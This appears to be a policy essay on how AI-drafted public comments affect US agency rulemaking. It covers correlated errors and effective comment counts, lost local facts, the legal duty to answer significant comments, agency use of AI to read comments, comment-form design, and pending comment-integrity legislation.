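Suppose the agency wants to know how long freight trains block the road through a town, and 20,000 people send estimates. The errors in these estimates have variance σ², a measure of their typical size. Part of each error is specific to the person, who may be remembering a bad day or guessing. The rest may come from a shared source, such as an AI assistant that suggested the same figure to everyone. The correlation *r* between any two people's errors is the share of the variance that comes from the shared source.

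Averaging the estimates shrinks the individual errors, because high guesses offset low ones. It does nothing to the shared error, which is the same in every letter. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is therefore:

$$r\sigma^2+\frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n}$$

If there were *m* independent estimates, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number:

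$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If *r* is 0, every comment counts in full, and if *r* is 1, all the comments together count as one. The table covers the values in between.

| Correlation *r* | 1,000 comments are worth | 20,000 comments are worth | 200,000 comments are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 950 | 995 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

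The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many people write. At a correlation of 0.01, where only 1% of the variance comes from a shared source, an agency learns almost nothing more about the blocked road from 200,000 letters than from 20,000.

These results assume that all the estimates are about equally reliable and that the agency gives them equal weight. If some pairs of comments are more correlated than others, *r* is the average over all pairs. If five assistants each gave 4,000 people one figure, and those people repeated it, *r* would be about 0.2 and the 20,000 letters would be worth five independent ones. The formula also assumes that the shared error is equally likely to make the estimates too high or too low. An agency that knew the direction and size of the assistants' bias could correct for it.

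The formula also works only for questions with a right answer, such as how long trains block a road or, if the agency wants to estimate it from comments, what share of the town opposes the gas trains. It doesn't apply to how many people wrote in opposition, which is just a count.

### Why similar wording does not settle the correlation

The correlation *r* describes errors, and letters can share wording without sharing errors. Suppose 50 residents each use a watch to time the trains, then ask the same assistant to write up the result. Their letters may be nearly identical apart from the number, but the measurements are independent, so *r* is close to zero. If 50 other residents read the same mistaken newspaper article and each write a letter by hand, their letters may share no sentences but all repeat the newspaper's error, so *r* is high.

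Letters may also agree because they are right. If every resident reports that the crossing is blocked for about 20 minutes, they may all have copied the figure, or the figure may be accurate. An agency can't distinguish these explanations using embeddings or shared phrases, so it should not convert a similarity score into a value of *r*.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source. If 400 letters give the same wrong year for a derailment, the writers almost certainly got it from one source, perhaps indirectly. Staff can check a few factual details that many letters mention and see whether the errors vary or repeat. This won't give a precise *r*, but it shows which claims need outside confirmation. Staff can then calculate the effective number for several plausible values of *r* and see whether the conclusion changes.

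Agreement among people with different sources of information also suggests a low correlation between their errors. Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) summarizes Maraam Dwidar's study of organizations that signed comments together on nearly 350 rules. Agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions that combined different kinds of organizations. They may also have political reasons for doing so, but giving more weight to a claim that a fire chief, a railway union and a gas company all accept makes statistical sense.

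The same reasoning applies to organizations that coordinate. Balla and colleagues counted campaigns by organization and found nearly 50 per rule, but *Policy Influence* points out that EPA rules rarely attract campaigns from more than two or three coalitions. An official who treated those campaigns as independent would greatly overestimate how many separate groups had examined the rule.

### How easily a rare fact disappears

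The effective number measures how well comments estimate something that many people know about. An agency also needs facts that only a few people know, and for those it matters whether anyone reports them.

Suppose one commenter in 1,000 would report a particular problem, such as a flooded crossing. The chance that a given comment does not mention it is 0.999, so the chance that none of 1,000 comments mentions it is 0.999 to the 1,000th power, or about 37%. The agency therefore has about a 63% chance of hearing about the problem.

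In DOCKETBench, arguments from experience made up 5.8% of human claims and 0.8% of gpt-5-mini's. If AI drafting reduced reports of the problem in the same proportion, one commenter in 7,250 would mention it, and the agency's chance of hearing about it from 1,000 comments would fall to 13%. The agency would need about seven times as many comments to get back to 63%. The table also shows two milder cases.

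| Effect of AI drafting | Commenters who report the problem | Chance that 1,000 comments reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Drops a fifth of the reports | 1 in 1,250 | 55% |
| Reduces reports from 5.8 to 0.8, for half of commenters | 1 in 1,757 | 43% |
| Reduces reports from 5.8 to 0.8, for all commenters | 1 in 7,250 | 13% |

These figures are illustrations. The last row is probably far too pessimistic, because the model in DOCKETBench had no user to tell it about a flooded crossing. That kind of detail is most likely to be lost when a resident who would have mentioned the crossing in her own letter lets the assistant choose the reasons. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

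The calculation still shows why an agency can't use the size of the docket to judge how much it has learned. A docket of 5,000 letters written as in the last row would be less likely to reveal the problem than 1,000 letters written without AI.

### Does it help that agencies weigh substance?

A common reply is that AI-homogenized comments don't matter much, because agencies respond to the substance of comments whatever their number. The GW Regulatory Studies Center took this view shortly after ChatGPT's release. It said that an agency's job is to identify the significant issues and explain how they affected its decision, and that EPA already answered large sets of similar comments together. It added that people were free to use any tool to express their views, so chatbots seemed unlikely to create new problems.

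This reply is convincing about repeated comments, since one answer on firefighter training serves all six thousand residents. The EPA evidence also suggests that flooding a docket with varied letters is unlikely to change the rule's text through volume alone.

The reply is weaker when an AI assistant has changed the substance of a comment. An agency can't weigh a problem, such as a flooded crossing, that no letter mentions, and it can't easily tell when an assistant has replaced a writer's reasons with more common ones.

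The points assistants raise instead may also be less useful than they look. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests merely to clarify wording led to changes more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Complaints about unclear provisions were among the models' most common objections in DOCKETBench. If AI-drafted comments follow the same pattern, commenters could succeed more often on average while raising fewer of the issues that matter most to them.

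The argument that AI helps more people write usable comments has a stronger basis. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, report that individuals sent 98% of the comments on a group of climate and energy rules. The vast majority of these were identical campaign letters with little about the writer's own life, while organizations sent long technical comments that agencies were more likely to use. With AI, someone who would have signed a form letter may explain a real problem in clear English, and someone who writes English poorly may comment for the first time. Either could tell an agency something it would not otherwise have learned.

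Help with writing doesn't remove every barrier to commenting. Cary Coglianese (2006) observed that commenting takes considerable technical understanding even when submitting a comment online is easy. In Arsenault and Kreps's experiment, people who had AI help wrote better comments but did not report understanding the policy any better. Holm and Goodwin argue that ordinary people contribute most through stories about their communities, which technical arguments tend to crowd out. If an AI assistant rewrites such a story to read like a lawyer's letter, the writer has to compete with lawyers at technical argument, usually without the evidence lawyers have.

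Whether the agency receives more rare facts depends on how many new people comment and how many facts each letter loses. If assistants drop a third of the rare facts, the number of commenters must rise by half for the agency to receive as many as before. If they drop half, it must double. After Change.org added its writing tool, the number of people starting petitions stayed close to what the researchers had forecast, so agencies should not assume that participation will rise enough. They also should not assume that a third of the rare facts will be lost, because people who type in their own facts may lose very few.

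### Expert agencies and boards

All the figures on what commenters achieve come from federal agencies, where career staff read the comments and the agency must publish its reasons. These agencies can resist even powerful correspondents. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from 2010 to 2022. The commission responded more to higher-quality comments, but no more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members. Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether final rules cited the comments, so the data would not show private pressure.

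Members of a local or state board work under different conditions. They may answer to voters or to the politicians who appointed them. They often receive the emails themselves, vote in public soon afterwards, and can explain a vote by pointing to what constituents want. The number of comments probably matters more to them, as several accounts of the South Coast vote suggest, but there is little research on how such boards respond to it.

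The closest evidence concerns Congress, and it is mixed. *Policy Influence* finds that members of Congress write to agencies more often about rules that attract mass comments, but controversial rules may attract both. Its abstract says that coalitions succeed more when they mobilize more legislators, but in the model that tests this, each additional member was associated with a gain of only 0.008 points on a five-point scale of success, which is indistinguishable from zero.

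Expert agencies also have political leaders, and presidents choose most of them. Potter notes that 47 campaigns had urged EPA to drop a rule on protected waters, and that President Trump cited opposition from farmers and ranchers when he ordered its repeal. A campaign that fails to persuade an agency's staff may still give the next administration a reason to reverse the staff's decision.

Elected officials can often legitimately care how many constituents object. A board member who gives weight to numbers needs an accurate count of real people before the vote, so board staff should check a sample of senders and find out how many live in the area. Staff at an expert agency working on a technical rule may do better to spend the same hours searching unread letters for unusual claims. When a rule depends on a judgment about acceptable risk, the agency needs to do both.

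### Recording people, claims and evidence separately

Officials can avoid many of these mistakes by keeping three records. The first counts the commenters on each side after removing repeat filings, and notes how many senders staff confirmed. The second counts the distinct claims, with each entered once no matter how many letters repeat it. The third shows how much evidence supports each claim, such as measurements, documents or first-hand accounts, and whether those sources are independent.

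For the gas-train rule, part of the record might look like this, with invented figures.

| Claim | People who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fire crews lack training for gas leaks | 5,400 | Training records from two fire chiefs |
| House prices near the line will fall | 2,300 | One study, which every letter cites and which covers a different kind of railway |
| The risk is not worth the benefit to the town | 1,900 | None needed, since this is a judgment about values |
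| The crossing beside the school floods every spring | 1 | A resident's account, which county road logs confirm |

How officials use the record should depend on the claim. For the judgment about risk, the number of people who share it matters, and staff should also report how many of them they could confirm. On house prices, 2,300 people citing the same study add little to the study itself. Officials should answer the report of the flooded crossing on its evidence, even though it came from only one person.

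Staff should include all three records in the summary for decision-makers. A board member who reads only a phrase such as "overwhelming opposition" can't know how many people wrote, how many different reasons they gave, or whether any of them supplied evidence.

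## Responding to comments and defending the rule in court

When the agency publishes its final rule, it replies to the points commenters raised. Opponents can then sue, and their lawyers can search the docket for a serious comment the agency didn't answer. If the docket is full of similar AI-drafted letters, the agency can answer nearly all of them in a few paragraphs and still lose the lawsuit because its staff missed a serious point in one sentence.

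### Which comments need an answer

The APA requires agencies to consider comments but doesn't expressly require them to respond. Courts added that duty, and for decades they treated an unanswered objection as a sign that a rule was "arbitrary and capricious", the Act's phrase for a decision without adequate reasons. In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court described responding as a step in the procedure itself, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". As SCOTUSblog's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* explains, the Court was deciding a different question, whether agencies must take comments before they significantly revise an interpretive rule, which sets out how an agency reads existing law.

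Agencies have to respond only to "significant" comments. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court defined these as comments that would matter to the decision if true and would require a change to the proposed rule if adopted. The court said agencies need not answer speculation without a factual or policy basis. An agency therefore doesn't need to reply individually to a letter that says only "I oppose the gas trains," but it may need to reply to a specific account of a flooded road, even if only one resident sent it.

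Judges review an agency's reasoning under *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision. According to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, an agency fails this review if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an implausible explanation.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows that failing to address a single concern from commenters can be enough to get a rule blocked. EPA had written a plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts from "upwind" states into others. It chose pollution controls by working out how much spending was cost-effective across all the upwind states together. Commenters worried that this amount might change if some states dropped out. EPA added a clause to keep the plan running however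 many states remained, but the majority found that the clause "sidestepped" the concern. The justices voted five to four to block enforcement while the lawsuit continued, because the challengers were likely to win.

The dissenters in *Ohio v. EPA* doubted that anyone had raised the issue clearly enough. FDLI's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* explains that the Clean Air Act bars courts from hearing objections that nobody raised with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period. The majority answered that challengers did not have to make the identical argument in their comments. EDGI's *SCOTUS Scrutiny and the Future of Public Commenting*, which criticizes the ruling, argues that it depended on one sentence in one comment. Even a commentator who preferred the dissent wrote in Notice & Comment's *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review* that the case could be important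 for predicting how courts will review agencies.

Nine justices disagreed about whether the same comments raised the issue, so an agency should not assume a court will find a vague comment too vague to require a reply. Commenters also take a risk if an AI assistant turns "the road by the school floods every spring" into "local infrastructure conditions may affect safety", because the letter may no longer be specific enough to require a reply or support a later lawsuit.

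### How agencies respond in practice

The share of comment groups that Spangher and colleagues linked to an agency reply ranged from 27% to 87%, and was 28% at EPA, 40% at the Department of Transportation and 65% at Health and Human Services. A low share doesn't prove that an agency neglected comments, because agencies don't have to answer insignificant ones. The researchers also took replies from final rules, so they may have missed some that agencies published separately.

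Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11%, and disagreed with 35%. For most of the rest, they only acknowledged the comment, or the software could not classify the reply.

The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of a comment and a related provision in a final rule. Agencies had adopted the comment's wording in 11% of pairs with modified provisions and 26% of pairs with added ones. They had met the concern in their own words in another 12% and 32%, respectively. In dockets with both a proposed and a final rule, agencies kept 49% of proposed provisions unchanged, dropped 43% and modified only 8%.

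Shared wording between a comment and a final rule also doesn't prove that the comment persuaded the agency. One commenter told the Federal Aviation Administration that a proposed restricted area would be active less than 36 days a year, so a temporary flight restriction would be a better fit. The final rule kept the restricted area and limited it to 36 days. The number matches, but the agency didn't adopt the commenter's argument, and both may have taken the number from an earlier document.

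Language models assigned all these labels, and people checked only a small sample. For the wording labels, an annotator reviewed 70 cases without seeing the model's answer and confirmed 80% of those the model had marked as adopted wording. The annotator also found adopted wording in most of the cases the model had labeled otherwise, so the true rate could be higher. But the researchers had highlighted the shared words, which may have made the annotator more likely to see adopted wording. For eleven other labeling steps, the main text reports 50 checks each, while the appendix describes ten each, done by one person who could see the model's label. The percentages are good enough to show that agencies often reject comments and sometimes copy their wording, but they can't support fine comparisons between agencies.

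An agency can have legal reasons to answer comments it does not intend to follow. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

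### The evidence commenters supply

A comment backed by evidence is harder for an agency to dismiss. *Honest Brokers* collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI policy, kept 2,664 and used a language model to extract their citations. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, trade associations and civil society groups had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

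The researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how much they relied on their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so most. However, 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own organization. About 42% of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, which journals had not yet reviewed when the comment arrived. Preprints are normal in AI research, so this share may be lower for a rule about railways.

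We can learn little about ordinary residents from these results, because the researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of which individuals had written. The researchers also did not check whether the sources supported the claims they were cited for, or whether officials used them. Those gaps matter more as people adopt AI assistants, which can add a dozen references to a letter in seconds. A long list of sources used to be a sign that someone had done some reading, but now staff have to open the sources to find out.

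### How AI drafting changes the agency's task

An agency can answer everyone who raised the same point with one reply, so AI drafting can save it some writing when it makes letters repeat each other. Staff still have to check that the letters raise no other points. Experts spend five minutes per comment on environmental reviews, and at that rate, reading 5,000 letters in full takes about 417 hours.

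AI assistants can also create more work for agencies by producing many plausible, legal-sounding objections. Jones and Ünel, both of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, observe in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that industry and interest groups already comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit. With an assistant, this strategy takes almost no effort. If an opponent raises 40 objections and the agency answers 39, the opponent may sue over the one left unanswered.

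Some objections will rest on cases or studies that don't exist. If the letters in a docket cite 300 different sources and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 75 hours, or about two working weeks. Staff can't discard a letter just because it contains an invented citation, since the argument may be sound without it. Nobody appears to have measured how much AI drafting increases or reduces an agency's total work.

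Both effects could arise in one docket. Suppose 5,000 AI-drafted letters oppose the gas-train rule. The agency's safety estimate assumes that fire crews can reach any derailed train by road within 15 minutes. Staff extract about 15,000 claims from the letters, of which only six are distinct.

| Claim | Letters | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Fire crews lack training for gas leaks | 4,600 | Give one reasoned reply that addresses the evidence |
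| The comment period was too short | 3,900 | Give one short reply |
| The definition of a populated area is unclear | 3,100 | Clarify the definition or explain why it is clear enough |
| The risk is not worth the benefit | 2,800 | Explain how it weighed the two |
| The rule conflicts with a court decision that staff can't find | 700 | Answer any legal argument that stands without the decision |
| Floods close the only road to the tracks by the school every spring | 1 | Check the claim and answer it separately |

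The claim about the road is significant because, if true, fire crews could not arrive in time for part of the year. The agency could accept the claim and require railroads to stop gas trains when the road floods, or it could keep the rule and explain, for example, that a fire station on the other side of the tracks can respond. If it wrote only that it had "considered all comments on emergency response", it would repeat EPA's mistake, because that sentence does not address the assumption.

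The agency might argue that one crossing is too minor to affect a national rule, and a judge might agree. But the letter casts doubt on the estimate for every town where floods cut off the tracks, so the agency should explain in the rule itself why the crossing is too minor to matter. If it waits until someone sues, it will probably be too late, because courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when issuing it.

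Suppose the agency's software files the letter under "emergency response" and leaves the flood out of its summary. The final rule then discusses training at length and never mentions road access. A town sues, and its lawyers find the letter in the public docket. They need to show only that the resident raised the point, that it mattered and that the agency did not answer it. The judge could send the rule back for a better explanation or vacate (cancel) it.

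A court that vacates a rule can currently cancel it for everyone, including people who did not sue. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows that, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the administration wins, an agency's failure to address one comment might undo a rule only for those who sued.

An agency has to catch every significant comment, so even a low miss rate leaves it at risk. Suppose a docket contains 20 significant points that appear in one letter each, and the agency has a 95% chance of catching each point. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. A 90% chance of catching them all would require catching each one about 99.5% of the time. Many missed points will never reach a judge, but opponents with AI tools can search a docket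 for them faster. An agency should run the same search before it publishes the rule, by comparing its list of claims with its draft replies.

### When AI reads or answers the comments

Chemnick (2025) reported in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* that EPA has said it may use AI to help read and respond to comments on some rules. The agency says people will still supervise the work. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting office that has since disbanded, planned to go further and use AI to repeal half of all federal regulations. According to Ascher and Lewis, the plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written proposal and 0.01 seconds per comment. At that rate, a person would spend 50 seconds on all 5,000 letters.

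Ascher and Lewis, of the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that approving AI output with so little review could break existing law. A federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may violate an official's duty to consider comments, and an AI summary could be skewed too. Agencies that use mathematical models must explain and defend their methods. By analogy, an agency that uses a language model would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusted the results.

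Aida is more concerned about replies that look thorough. An official who wanted to ignore the public could tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A manager could give an employee the same order, but the employee might develop doubts while writing and is more likely than a model to push back. Aida wants agencies to disclose when they use AI on comments, and perhaps which models and prompts they used.

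Jones and Ünel think a judge is unlikely to ask how AI contributed if the final rule is well reasoned and answers the significant comments, unless something else raises suspicion. Nothing in the APA forbids computer tools, and agencies already hire contractors to read and summarize comments. But Jones and Ünel warn that evidence of AI use could persuade a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons to rule against the agency.

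The two sides disagree less about missed comments than about fluent but thoughtless replies. If software overlooks the flooded road, a court can find the omission by comparing the docket with the rule, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a model missed it. But Jones and Ünel are probably right that most courts won't notice when a model writes a convincing reply that no official has thought about. Disclosure would therefore help most with the problem Aida describes.

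*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) recommends against using a model when checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work. Summarizing comments may be such a task, because the only sure way to find a missed comment is to read them all. The essay suggests comparing a model's summaries of past dockets with the agency's own analysis. Neither this comparison nor an audit with planted claims can show that the tool missed nothing in the current docket.

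Former federal officials have also warned that courts may overturn rules that agencies made with AI, according to SEJ's summary of an August 2026 Bloomberg report. It cites the duty to give reasons and a computer scientist's remark that people generally can't see how current AI systems reach their conclusions. This objection is serious if a model decides what the rule should be, but weaker if the model only sorts letters, because officials can check the sorting against the letters and give their own reasons for the rule. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) raises the broader difficulty that scholars developed their ideas about arbitrary decisions assuming that people make them.

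As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an agency's use of AI to read or answer comments on a proposed rule. The nearest cases concern grants. In one, an employee used an AI platform to flag humanities grants connected with "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Bloomberg (2026) reported that the employee had not defined the term in the prompts and did not know how the platform interpreted it. The government terminated more than 1,400 grants. An agency that prompts a model to find "significant" comments should expect lawyers to ask how the model interpreted that word.

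The other case involved new conditions that the Department of Health and Human Services had placed on teen pregnancy prevention grants. Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked them as "likely arbitrary and capricious", according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Of seven articles the department had cited, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals it named. Cooper called such citations a hallmark of AI but did not need proof of how the department had produced them. If an agency cited invented studies in its response to comments, opponents could also expose them by looking them up.

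## Changing how agencies ask for comments

If the resident by the railway leaves the flooded crossing out of her letter, agency staff can't recover that fact with better software or more careful reading. An agency can lose less of this information by changing what it asks people, how they submit their answers and where else it looks for information. Some of these changes also make it easier to tell unconnected commenters from organized campaigns, but nearly all of them risk keeping some people from commenting.

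| Remedy | Harm it addresses | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about experience and local facts | Lost claims | People whose problem no question covers |
| Separate fields for position and reasons | Lost claims, wrong merges | People who struggle with forms |
| Word limits | Claims lost in long comments | Commenters with technical evidence |
| Web form or post instead of email | False attribution, if the form checks senders | People who rely on email |
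| Disclosure of AI use | None reliably | Honest users, if officials discount their comments |
| Labels on mass comments | Missed duplicates | Individuals whom staff mislabel |
| Assistants that ask for facts before drafting | Lost claims, wrong merges | People who can't or won't use them |
| Surveys, panels and outreach | Lost claims, misread public opinion | People nobody selects or contacts |

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on real dockets, so most of the evidence is indirect.

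### Questions and forms

Most online dockets offer commenters an empty text box. Someone who doesn't know what to write there may ask a chatbot for "a comment opposing this rule" and receive the usual arguments. For the gas-train proposal, an agency could ask for what a chatbot doesn't know:

1. Do you support the rule, oppose it or want changes?
2. How do you know the places the trains would pass through?
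3. What have you seen there that could affect safety? Please say where and when.
4. What should the agency change?
5. Is there anything else the agency should know?

The third question gives the resident an obvious place to mention the crossing and asks for a location and date, which staff can check against county road logs. The agency should print the questions in the proposal as well as on the form, because many people will paste the proposal into an assistant, which may then ask them the questions.

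Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether such questions bring in more local facts. The indirect evidence is encouraging, since gpt-5 came closer to real commenters' claims when Spangher and colleagues let it draw on facts from other dockets. But a commenter can paste the questions into a chatbot and submit whatever experience it invents. Staff would then have more false accounts to check, though one with a place and a date is easier to disprove than a vague one.

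Questions also reflect what the agency has already thought of. Officials who never considered road access may ask only about noise and accidents, so the form needs the open question at the end. The agency can't reject a letter for ignoring the questions, because the APA doesn't limit comments to what the agency asked.

Separate fields on the comment form would make grouping more accurate. Two supporters of a campaign might send the same 180 words, each with 20 words of their own in the middle. Their letters would share 176 of 220 distinct three-word runs, or 80%, so software would probably treat them as near-duplicates. If the form puts personal observations in their own field, the software can compare the 20 words separately and find almost nothing in common. Staff can then count the shared text once and read both observations.

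Agencies could also ask where commenters live or what stake they have. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, planning scholar Nader Afzalan suggests asking for a ZIP code, or asking people who comment on bike lanes whether they cycle regularly. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to hybrid commenting, favors small checks such as ZIP codes because fear of data leaks can discourage people from commenting. The answers would help a local board see how many objections come from its own area, although a fraudster can enter a false local ZIP code.

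Federal agencies have a legal reason to keep questions about commenters optional. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, they usually need OMB's approval before asking ten or more people the same questions. OMB's rules exempt general requests for comments, as long as people don't have to give information about themselves, other than who they are, to have their comments fully considered.

Word limits are harder to justify. They would make comments faster to read, and PNNL's comment-reading tool missed more in longer documents. But organizations often put their data in long comments, and a strict limit would remove the evidence along with the padding. Regulations.gov sensibly limits its text box to 5,000 characters but accepts attachments. An agency could also ask anyone who attaches a long document to list its main points in the box. The list would help staff find the claims, though they would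 still need to read the document in case the commenter's AI assistant left one out.

### Ireland's closed inbox

In April 2026, Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped accepting appeals by email because of AI. The office decides appeals from people whose requests for environmental information have failed. They must now appeal by web form or post, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026).

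Internal emails show that some appeals were so long that officials feared missing or misinterpreting the actual request. Staff hoped the form would help by limiting the number of words and making the request quicker to find. One official doubted that it would have any effect, since people could paste AI text into it. Another worried about accessibility and suggested keeping other ways to submit appeals while encouraging use of the form. The office says its access officer helps anyone with a disability who needs assistance.

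These reasons suggest that the change mainly makes claims less likely to get lost in pages of irrelevant material. It does little about false attribution unless the office also checks who is using the form. The records contain no before-and-after figures, and one official wrote that the office had not yet seen many long AI-generated appeals. A spokesperson later reported a "significant increase" in AI use but no evidence of automated appeals.

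The appeals office is also an imperfect model for a rulemaking agency because it charges €50 per appeal, which discourages bulk filing, and each appeal concerns one person's request. A fee for commenting on a US rule would shut out many of the people whose local knowledge the agency lacks. Closing the inbox would be less of a barrier for them, especially if they could still comment by mail, but people who find forms difficult would lose the simplest way to comment.

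As of early December 2026, no British or European agency appears to have announced a similar change to its consultations on proposed rules in response to AI. Agencies there may soon face the same pressure. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing projects and automatically submits it against every project under review. A planning office that received these objections would learn that someone dislikes new housing, but little about the site.

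### Asking commenters whether they used AI

An agency could add a box that people tick if an AI assistant helped write their comment. The number of ticked boxes would give a rough lower bound on AI use in the docket, which detectors can only estimate. Officials care more about whether the commenter supplied the facts, and the box would not show that.

Disclosure is also hard to enforce, because an agency can't prove AI use from the text alone. Honest commenters are the most likely to disclose. If a docket has 300 AI-drafted comments, 250 might come from real people and 50 from a contractor using stolen names. If 60% of the real people disclose and the contractor doesn't, the agency will see 150 disclosures, all from real people. Officials who gave disclosed comments less weight would penalize those 150 people and none of the fakes. They would also penalize people who need help with writing,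 a group that seemed to benefit in Arsenault and Kreps's experiment.

If agencies want disclosure, they would learn more by asking whether an organization supplied the text. An advocacy group could attach a campaign number to every letter sent through its website. Staff could then group AI rewordings without comparing their wording, and would miss many fewer duplicates. This would work only for groups willing to identify themselves, but Judge-Lord found that deceptive campaigns are rare, so it could cover a large share of mass comments.

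Some legislators want stronger measures. In February 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill that would let public agencies ignore feedback generated by AI. It would also state that "person" and "member of the public" in the state's open-meeting and public-records laws do not include AI systems. Letting agencies ignore AI-generated feedback could harm the resident if officials decide that an assistant "generated" her letter. The definitions seem harmless to her, because she is a person whatever tool she uses.

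Cabaldon argues that commenting used to take some effort, which showed officials how much people cared, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero. This is a loss for anyone who uses comments to gauge public feeling. But the effort also kept some people from commenting for reasons unrelated to how much they cared. Hickler points out that online commenting opened the process to people with caregiving duties, shift work or disabilities. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which campaigned for the South Coast rules, fears that AI comments will make all comments less credible while the new safeguards discourage real people from commenting.

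### Federal guidance and two bills

The main federal advice on these problems is ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). It recommends a shared tool for finding duplicates and lets agencies post one example of a set of identical comments if they explain what they did and report how many there were. It also advises agencies to flag computer-generated comments where feasible, publish their policies, and let people who find their names on comments they didn't send ask for removal or anonymity, even after the comment period closes.

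ACUS's advice on stolen names is still sound, though it helps only people who find out their names were used. Its advice on flagging computer-generated comments no longer works well. It made sense when the typical computer-generated comment came from a script, but ACUS defined these comments by whether a person or software supplied the substance, and staff can't determine that from the text. An agency that used an AI detector to follow the advice would flag many ordinary commenters. ACUS recommendations are not binding, so agencies may ignore them.

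Congress has considered turning some of this advice into law. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored the Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024, and several Democrats supported it in committee, including Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat (House Oversight Committee, 2024). The House considered it under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority to pass (Congressional Record, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*). One supporter told the House that agencies sometimes received the same paragraph thousands of times, and that the bill would let them post one sample if they also gave the total number received (Vote Smart, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*). The House passed the bill, but it never became law.

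Higgins introduced a successor, H.R. 9643, in 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) is almost identical to its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024). The bill would require agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment, and to make a reasonable effort to identify mass comments and label them in the docket. It defines mass comments as those, identical in wording or substance, that different people or organizations submit in large numbers as part of an organized effort. It does not require commenters to disclose AI use.

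In July 2026 James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). It keeps the human check and the labels but drops the provisions letting agencies post a single sample with a count. The committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) does not mention single samples in its summary of the approved bill, so the committee probably adopted Comer's version.

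Dropping that option would protect the resident. Under the original text, an agency that mistook her letter for a variation on a campaign's could have left it out of the public docket, while under Comer's version the letter would appear with an incorrect label. Neither version gives her a way to contest the label. The residents' letters are not mass comments under the bill's definition, because nobody organized them, but staff would have to work that out from letters that look organized.

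The human check would probably be less effective than intended, because it can't stop a person from typing in stolen names. Regulations.gov already uses reCAPTCHA, so agencies with their own systems are the most likely to change. An ordinary inbox can't check whether a human sent an email, so the bill might also lead agencies to close their inboxes, as the Irish office did.

The bill's deadlines raise another problem.

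| Time after enactment | Who must act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | OMB | Issue guidance on human checks and mass comments |
| 1 year | Each agency | Adopt a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments |
| 18 months | Agencies and the General Services Administration | Update websites, including Regulations.gov |
| 2 years | GAO | Report on how to identify computer-generated comments and how common they are |

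Agencies would therefore decide how to treat computer-generated comments a year before GAO recommended how to recognize them. The bill also states that nothing in it affects how agencies consider mass comments, but it doesn't say the same about computer-generated ones. An agency might take this omission as permission to discount them, although the APA would still require it to consider any relevant material they contain. Congress could fix both problems by asking for GAO's report first and extending the mass-comment provision to any comment that a person chose to send.

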